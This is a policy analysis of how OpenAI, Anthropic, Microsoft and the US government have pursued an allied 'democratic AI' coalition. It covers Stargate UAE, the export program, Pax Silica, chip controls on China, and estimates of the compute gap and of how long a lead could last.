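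| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and any country under a US arms embargo | No access to democratic AI systems, and strict controls on chips |

The main difference between Tier I and Tier II is where the chips end up. An autocracy that could stop chips from being smuggled out and had no ties to Beijing would not belong in Tier II or Tier III. To enter Tier I, it would have to promise to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms" for its citizens. Lehane did not say what would count as keeping that promise or what would happen to a government that broke it. He wanted to stop Tier I data centres from supporting military or intelligence work for human rights violators, but he did not say who these were.

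He explained the reasoning in sales terms. The "total addressable market", meaning everyone who might buy a product, was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable" market was the countries within it that preferred to build on "democratic rails", and he urged Washington to help as many of them as possible to commit. These terms make a preference for American suppliers look like a sign of democratic intent.

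The Trump administration scrapped the Biden rule without adopting OpenAI's version. By then OpenAI had begun making its own offers to governments.

### What each side gives and gets

OpenAI for Countries grew out of Stargate, a project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Other governments asked for similar projects. OpenAI said it would help build them and aimed for ten in the first phase.

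The partner country helps pay for a data centre within its borders, so its data stays there. It also gets a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, for uses such as healthcare and education. OpenAI and the country both put money into a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner invests in Stargate's data centres in the United States. This means OpenAI can expand abroad largely with outside funding, and raise some of the money it needs in the United States from the same governments.

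OpenAI keeps control of the models it offers to partners. In a paper on security, it said that nobody would have access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It would review each new model before releasing it to a partner and might decide that some were too dangerous for certain places. The paper also lists three principles behind the programme: extending OpenAI's technological lead, building a broad coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

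Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia that OpenAI would provide the engine and countries the steering, Schwartz (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, said on the same panel that this was "probably as sovereign as it will get". He was probably right, given what it costs to train a frontier model, but a government in this position has control only for as long as OpenAI keeps supplying the technology.

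The US government can also block a project, because the data centres need American chips and exporting them may require a licence. Partner countries therefore depend on whoever is president as well as on OpenAI. Lehane told Axios in May 2025 that OpenAI would work closely with the US government to decide where it could offer its technology.

OpenAI drew attention to this dependence, perhaps without meaning to, when it pitched the plan to Europe a month later. In OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane pointed out that Americans and Europeans had built the world's "financial rails" together, and he wanted them to do the same for AI. Those rails have spread prosperity, but they have also let Washington cut off banks and whole countries, including some that European companies wanted to trade with. A European government could reasonably ask whether it would face similar pressure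 over AI, especially now that Washington has once made Anthropic cut off foreign users.

### Stargate UAE

The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI announced the deal on 22 May 2025, a week after Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and thanked him for making it possible. G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips there, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. Its power use would roughly match the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank also joined. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the first 200 megawatts would start operating in 2026, and the site could eventually serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population. The UAE would become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

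The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The Emiratis agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, on top of the $1.4 trillion they had already promised to invest in the US economy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of Stargate's founding investors and had bought shares in OpenAI in 2024. Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's partner, customer and part-owner, so the company has reasons to choose it that have nothing to do with democracy.

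The UAE also loosened its ties to Chinese technology, which matters to the coalition. G42 used to rely on Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing the equipment. This is good evidence that access to American chips can change what a country does, at least when it is rich, already friendly to the United States and eager for the best chips. The Commerce Department did not approve sales to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips until November 2025.

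In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed the site on a map, next to an air base that American aircraft use.

According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), six people told Reuters that the UAE government has since been rethinking how and where to build the five-gigawatt project. It would spread smaller sites across the country instead of building one campus covering ten square miles. Planners have discussed putting some of the sites underground, surrounding them with air defences and housing the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters could not establish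 whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

In October 2026 El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase, of 200 megawatts, as almost finished, and quoted an executive of a state-owned AI company who said that work had never stopped. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of the planned cluster's capacity and 4% of the campus's.

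OpenAI has become more involved with the Emirati government. Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November 2026, on matters including government permits and the investments of Mubadala, a state fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

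### When the partner is not a democracy

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Its national council can only advise, and the rulers decide who may vote for half of its members. In 2018 a court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over social media posts.

None of this in itself breaks OpenAI's definition, because the definition concerns AI. But the UAE is a hard test of the part about government control, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI's rule against using AI to amass control would have to apply to him to have any effect in Abu Dhabi. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI wanted to protect individual freedoms. The company's announcement of the Emirati deal mentioned democratic values but described no way to check how the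 government used the technology and no penalty for misuse.

OpenAI's account of how the partnership began suggests that considerations other than democracy came first. Rod Solaimani, who leads its policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency, WAM, that talks started in 2023 (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). He said they were about whether there would be enough chips and energy, and which countries had the vision and ability to use AI for their people's benefit. These are sensible questions for a company choosing where to build, but they would not lead it to prefer a democracy.

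OpenAI's main reply is that such countries would otherwise turn to China. Lehane argued in his submission that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the US government moved slowly. He expected China to spread its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of loans and construction projects abroad, as it had done with Huawei's equipment. The worry is plausible, since the UAE has used Huawei in the past.

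The argument is weaker for data centres than for models. China would struggle to fill a one-gigawatt site abroad with chips, because Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's. Without American approval, Abu Dhabi would probably have had a smaller data centre for some years, rather than an equally large Chinese one. By contrast, anyone can download China's open-weight models for free.

But hosting an American data centre doesn't stop a country from using Chinese models. In September 2025, four months after the Stargate deal, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models. Evtimov had said in Malaysia that countries would need to use open-source models for some purposes. The Emiratis therefore have a third option of their own, combining American chips and ChatGPT with a model of partly Chinese origin.

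Some American critics of China opposed the deal for the opposite reason. They argued that it put advanced technology at risk in a country with ties to Beijing. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the investment as "hugely beneficial for the United States", which is easier to show than that it was good for democracy.

OpenAI's reply also applies to any government that China would be willing to supply, however repressive, so long as the chips stay out of Chinese hands. A company that relied on it alone would have no grounds for refusing any government outside Tier III.

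### The later agreements

In the first seven months after the UAE deal, OpenAI announced agreements in at least six more countries. Most of the countries that followed are democracies, so the UAE is not typical of the programme.

| Country | Announced | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 2025 | A 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik, with the companies Nscale and Aker, and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 |
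| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, with Nscale |
| Germany | September 2025 | OpenAI's models for public bodies, supplied through the software company SAP |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Memory chips for Stargate from Samsung and SK Hynix, and studies for local data centres |
| Argentina | October 2025 | A letter of intent with Sur Energy for a site of up to 500 megawatts |
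| Australia | December 2025 | A preliminary agreement with the data centre company NextDC for a site in Sydney |

Some of these announcements, such as the Argentine letter, committed nobody to build anything. The arrangements also differ too much to count as membership of a single coalition. Germany mainly buys a service, while South Korea supplies memory that Stargate needs, which gives it more bargaining power than any of the others. None of the six had to promise to support the rest or to join in denying chips to China. OpenAI has signed up customers and suppliers separately, and only governments could turn them into an alliance.

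### Microsoft and Google

In January 2025, before OpenAI for Countries existed, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar case for exports in an essay called *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*. He expected China to offer developing countries subsidised AI, as it had done with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and thought that whichever country moved first would be hard to displace. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. Smith wanted the US government to help American companies sell abroad quickly, with export controls that protected security without holding those companies back.

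Smith appealed more to trust in American products than to democracy, so he avoided OpenAI's difficulty of reconciling "democratic AI" with a partnership with the UAE, which is not a democracy. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, in 2024. The Trump administration later set up a similar export programme.

Google said more about values and less about what it would do. In February 2025 two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments that shared these values to work together, including on national security. Human rights are a broader test than anything in OpenAI's definition. But on the same day Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. When the White House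 asked for comments on its AI strategy, Google argued that export rules should not place "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, according to a summary in the law and policy journal Just Security.

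## How far have the United States and its allies adopted these plans?

The White House published its strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The plan's foreign policy section resembles what the companies had asked for. The administration promised to export American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and to keep the best chips and chipmaking tools away from adversaries. If allies didn't match American export controls, it was prepared to press them with tariffs or with rules that extend American law to foreign products.

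Since then, the administration has done much more to sell American AI than to withhold it. It has set up an export programme and formed a group of 24 countries, but it has licensed sales of advanced chips to China, which Congress is now trying to ban. No government has adopted the central bargain in Amodei's plan, in which a coalition shares the benefits of AI with countries that meet its standards and confronts those that don't.

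### The export programme

On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, consortia of companies assemble packages of everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and servers to models and applications. The government then helps sell the packages.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, gave details at a summit in India in February 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, partner countries would be able to connect their own leading AI companies to American technology. They could also get financing through the World Bank and American credit agencies, and a new "tech corps" within the Peace Corps could help them use AI for public services. Local AI companies could therefore have a larger role than they do in OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments OpenAI's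 models.

The call for proposals followed in March. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), some consortia would permanently offer a complete package, while others would form for a particular deal. Both kinds could get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit, and help from officials in promoting their bids to foreign governments.

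The selection criteria are mostly about competing with China. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a package normally qualifies as American if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. Foreign companies can take part unless they are in China or under Chinese control. Applicants must name a target market and their foreign competitors there, and their case is stronger if the customer might otherwise buy from China. None of the criteria Mondaq lists concerns how the customer's government treats its people.

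The department had chosen 33 consortia by 19 November 2026, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The programme had been renamed by then because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. OpenAI and Anthropic may be taking part, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

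Being chosen for the AI Exports Program does not guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The programme will help the coalition if it wins customers who would otherwise have bought from Huawei, but it is too new to have shown that it does.

### Pax Silica

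The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The first partners included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, but also the United Arab Emirates, according to IBTimes UK's *US-Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. The department said the group was "not about isolating others". IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the group had 24 members, and that 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI.

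Pax Silica is the closest thing governments have set up to the coalition Amodei described that same month, but its members commit to much less. They have signed a declaration that, unlike a treaty, does not appear to bind them, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Members also don't have to be democracies. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan belong.

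On 15 November, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They cited a shared interest in "sovereignty, security, and prosperity", which non-democracies can also hold. They agreed that sensitive technologies need protection and that they should cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export controls.

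The signatories also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, covering rules that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI itself. The list does not include mutual defence or a ban on AI-powered repression, both of which Amodei proposed for his coalition. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, although Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan has endorsed Pax Silica through a separate joint statement with the United States.

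The group is not meant to slow AI down. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, told participants in June that "there's no ceiling to technology". Trump has also refused to slow AI down.

### Chips for China

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified for the company before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In his written statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he asked the government to refuse sales of chips as powerful as the H200, make allies' controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as America's, and stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. He also proposed that allied countries develop voluntary standards for "trusted AI" together.

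Six days later, Trump allowed H200 sales to China. The conditions included a third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's US sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

The scale of the approvals became public only in November 2026, when a House committee released licensing records. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The total is about 25 times the number of chips the department had approved for the Emirati company G42, though G42's Blackwell chips are more powerful.

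None of the licensed chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. So the approvals show how far policy departed from Anthropic's request, but probably overstate how much computing power China gained. Some chips may be arriving by other routes, though. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

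The administration eventually did much of what Anthropic had asked on renting computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains the Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the law treats the exporter as knowing that it needs a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

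The rule also created problems for some of America's partners. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and, except in deals among preapproved companies, to the Emirates. Israeli chip designers can't get the "authorized" status open to companies from many other allied countries, which disrupts their business unless the department has already approved them individually. All three governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but faces the same new licence requirement as Indonesia, which has not joined.

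### The bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the president, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that three measures on chips had been added to the bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
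|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to countries such as China, as it can with major arms sales. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version would put the best chips off limits to China for good, whether bought or rented |
| MATCH Act | Make the government press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment, and impose those controls itself if they don't |
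| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to track where advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling |

Of the three, the MATCH Act matters most to allies. Officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories the act covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Commerce Department would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls. If talks failed, the department would restrict the foreign-made equipment under American law. No factory in China could buy the immersion lithography machines that the chipmaker SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips.

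The bill also covers repairs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers can't service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. American companies therefore lose business to allied competitors while the factories keep running. That is a good reason to want common rules, but the bill would get them by threatening the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose cooperation any coalition needs.

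In September, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove the OVERWATCH provisions from the defence bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their political position then weakened. *The New York Times* reported in late October that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Jensen Huang. Beijing denies this, and Huang says he never believed she was a spy. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

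All three measures were in the Senate's version of the defence bill by November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had suggested changes but had not endorsed any of the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Congress had passed none of them as of 3 December.

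### How allies have responded

The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said on 25 November during a visit to Beijing, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, but the point matters to the coalition because an embargo that helps China build its own supply chain would shorten any lead.

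Other allies accept American technology while trying to depend on it less. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In January 2025, the British government accepted a proposal for a public unit to secure a national stake in frontier AI, and Britain later agreed to host a Stargate site. South Korea chose five teams to build national models, while its memory-chip makers agreed to supply Stargate.

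According to the Atlantic Council, European governments fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. The fear has some basis, because the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models in June 2026. European data centres would give Europeans more control over data and models. But Europe has no maker of AI chips to rival Nvidia, so it would still depend on the United States, which could refuse to license more chips.

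So far, joining the American projects has required little of governments. The Philippines signed the Pax Silica declaration and expects an industrial hub north of Manila, though the hub still has to attract investors. Since August 2026, the State Department has run a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). A customer of the export programme may get financing and quicker licences, but it becomes more dependent on American suppliers and on the officials who license them.

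The larger costs would come from the MATCH Act and fall on the Netherlands and Japan because of what their companies make, regardless of which declarations their governments had signed. The bill would give neither country anything to make up for the lost sales.

### Which requests became policy

There is already an American export programme, a supply-chain group with no binding commitments, and a set of export controls that change with the politics in Washington. The common safety rules, mutual defence and standard on repression are still only Amodei's proposals. The table shows the status of the companies' main requests in early December 2026.

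| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promote American AI abroad | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | Policy since July 2025 |
| Make it easier to build data centres and power plants | OpenAI | Trump signed a law to speed up permits on 3 December 2026 |
| Stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad | Anthropic | Commerce Department rule since November 2026 |
| Sell China no H200-class chips | Anthropic | Rejected in December 2025, but Congress is considering a ban |
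| Make allies match American controls on equipment | Anthropic | In the MATCH Act, which Congress has not passed |
| Give the best access to countries that commit to democratic AI | OpenAI | Not adopted |
| Agree on standards for trusted AI with allies | Anthropic | Pax Silica may discuss security, but has no such standards |
| Slow the gains in capability | Anthropic | Rejected by Trump |

The best evidence that a company changed policy concerns Nvidia, which wanted the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. In late 2025 he met Trump, and Congress then dropped a bill that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The White House had opposed that bill. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, the Commerce Department later showed Nvidia its draft conditions for the sales, and the company passed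 on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any. Trump may also have wanted the sales for his own reasons, including the government's share of the proceeds.

On exports and permits, it is more likely that the administration already agreed with OpenAI than that OpenAI persuaded it. OpenAI asked for both before the administration acted, but so did many others, and Trump already wanted to sell American technology and build more power plants. The permit law also covers energy projects unrelated to AI. Neenan (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that the telecoms industry welcomed it too.

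Anthropic's successes look more like good timing than influence. The rule on renting chips came almost a year after Chhabra asked for it, but only about three weeks after *The New York Times* reported the suspicions about the former Megaspeed executive. The administration had also been in a public dispute with Anthropic that summer, so it was unlikely to defer to the company. Senator Pete Ricketts, who chaired Chhabra's hearing, introduced the MATCH Act four months later, but he was already working on tighter controls and had introduced another bill to restrict chip exports the same month that Chhabra testified.

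## Could the coalition hold a lead, and would the lead give it leverage?

The coalition can probably keep a large advantage in chips until about 2030. That advantage is less certain to keep its models more than a year ahead, and there is little evidence so far that China would respond to such a lead with concessions. Amodei's plan needs all three, because withholding chips helps only if it leaves China with worse models, and better models give the coalition leverage only if they change what Beijing is willing to do.

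### How much more compute the United States has

The figures Anthropic cites for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, appear in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might make. The 4% and 2% come from his high estimate, in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle estimate assumes half as many, which puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's total and then 1%. Anthropic therefore used the numbers more favourable to China, though it presented them as a simple forecast.

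Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar result by working out how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million.

Huawei has relied on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an extreme case that Epoch considered, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output rises to 11% of Nvidia's.

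Chip output is a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use, because older chips keep working and companies also import, rent and smuggle chips. Broader comparisons give very different ratios. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces where chips have ended up since 2022, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares total capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted only chips made in 2026 and assumed that China neither imports nor smuggles any. Anthropic attributes its ratio to "one study" and doesn't explain what the study counted.

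| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times (72% of the world total against 10%) | Epoch AI |
| Total compute in 2025 | Roughly 10 times | RAND |
| American compute against that of China's AI sector, if Washington tightens its controls | About 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 | More than 25 times | Epoch AI |
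| AI chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times | Institute for Progress |

The lower ratios are closest to what developers can use today, while the higher ones suggest how far the gap could grow if the controls held.

The gap depends on Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that Trump's decision on the H200 could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. Adjusted for performance, that would be about four times as many as China could make itself that year. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), published in June, reported that the Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy them.

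### From compute to months

No standard formula converts chips into months, and Anthropic gives no calculation for its lead of 12 to 24 months, but the lead can be roughly estimated. According to McGuire, the compute that developers use to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If China has one-eleventh as much compute as the United States and both grow at this rate, China would need to grow its compute 11-fold to reach today's American level. That would take ln 11 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.67 years, or about 20 months.

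A follower also benefits from better methods discovered in the meantime. Amodei estimated that reaching a given level of performance takes about a quarter as much compute each year as it did the year before. If Chinese developers learned every new method as soon as the Americans did, their effective compute would grow almost 17-fold a year (4.2 × 4), and they would match an American model after about 10 months. The 20-month figure holds only if they learn each method 20 months after the Americans do.

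This is crude, because it treats each country's compute as if a single developer used all of it. But it makes Anthropic's range look plausible, and it suggests that the spread of ideas matters about as much as the supply of chips. An 11-fold compute advantage could mean a lead of 20 months or 10, depending on how well American companies keep their methods secret.

The gap has been shorter than Anthropic wants. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that it was "at least several months". On Epoch's index of model capabilities, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, and the gap varied from four to 14 months. To reach even the bottom of Anthropic's range, the United States would have to add about five months to that average and hold it there.

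### How the lead leaks

Anthropic believes that Chinese companies have stayed close mainly by getting round the controls. If so, better enforcement would lengthen the lead.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by how much each might sell. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught.

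If the central estimate is right, stopping all of this smuggling would have raised the American advantage by half. By the rough calculation above, that would add two to three months to the lead, which would help but would not be enough on its own to extend it from seven months to 12.

Trade records support this. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some buyers want very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. A few dozen chips can't train a frontier model, but they can run one, so controls are better at slowing Chinese developers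 than at keeping AI away from the Chinese military.

Chinese companies can rent computing power from offshore data centres without any chips entering China. Epoch left this out of its estimate because renting was generally legal at the time. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company both owned and operated, so these companies depend on foreign providers. Renting is therefore easier to stop than smuggling, because Washington can put pressure on the providers. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule is meant to apply that pressure, but it will work only if providers are honest about their customers.

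Distillation also shortens a lead, because a developer gets much of a stronger model's skill without running the experiments that produced it. Anthropic says that Chinese companies also use American models as research assistants. There is less public evidence on particular cases. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling one of its models but disclosed no evidence.

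Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to do it well. A company can also protect a model by releasing it to very few people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this conflicts with the companies' other aim of getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. Partners can't build on a model they can't use, and every new customer might pass on the model's answers.

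### Are the controls building up Huawei?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that the chip controls will be self-defeating. According to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, he reasons that denying chips to China can work only for a limited time, and that the longer it lasts, the faster China builds its own industry.

Huawei is selling more AI chips. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Bernstein, a research firm, projects that Chinese companies will make 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that capacity will exceed demand by 2028, according to Forkast.

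Epoch AI explains how the controls could help Huawei improve as well as sell more. Part of Nvidia's strength is its software, which it has refined for years with help from demanding customers. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to work with Huawei's, and Huawei can fix the faults they find. Progress has been limited so far. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

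Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund, and that its chipmakers are still far behind. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing will probably favour domestic chips through procurement rules whatever Washington does. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200 supports both arguments.

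This answer works well for the Chinese government but less well for Chinese companies. Until recently, most of them bought from Nvidia and did not need a domestic supplier. The controls gave them a commercial reason to help one.

The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts for Huawei also measure different things. Bernstein compares Chinese production with Chinese demand, and Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia. China could make every AI chip its companies buy and still have a small fraction of America's compute. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese-made machines for printing the most advanced chips until after 2030, and thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

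The controls could therefore protect a lead for several years while weakening another source of leverage, China's dependence on American chips. Once Chinese companies have learned to do without those chips, offers to restore supply and threats to withhold it will matter less to Beijing.

### What a year or two would allow

If the coalition did get its lead of 12 to 24 months, the clearest use would be in computer security, where the side with the better model can find and repair weaknesses before the other side can exploit them. Even a few months would help, because the repairs would last after the lead was gone. This doesn't require China to do anything, so the coalition would benefit even if the rest of the plan failed.

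RAND makes a different case for leading, based on the number of chips rather than the quality of the models. It compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if its rival's models are equally good. If this is right, the gap in compute matters more than the gap in models, and distillation can't close the compute gap. But these economic gains build up gradually, so a rival would have time to adjust.

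A lead matters militarily if it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, and if the advantage lasts beyond the next model release. Military power also depends on the minerals, factories and trained units behind AI-driven drones, as Bauschard points out, and China is strong in much of what he lists. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rates China dominant in connected devices but puts the G7 countries and their partners ahead in digital applications and services.

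Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting them into physical products than about the frontier. If that's right, the Chinese government would still notice a two-year gap, but would find it less alarming than Amodei expects.

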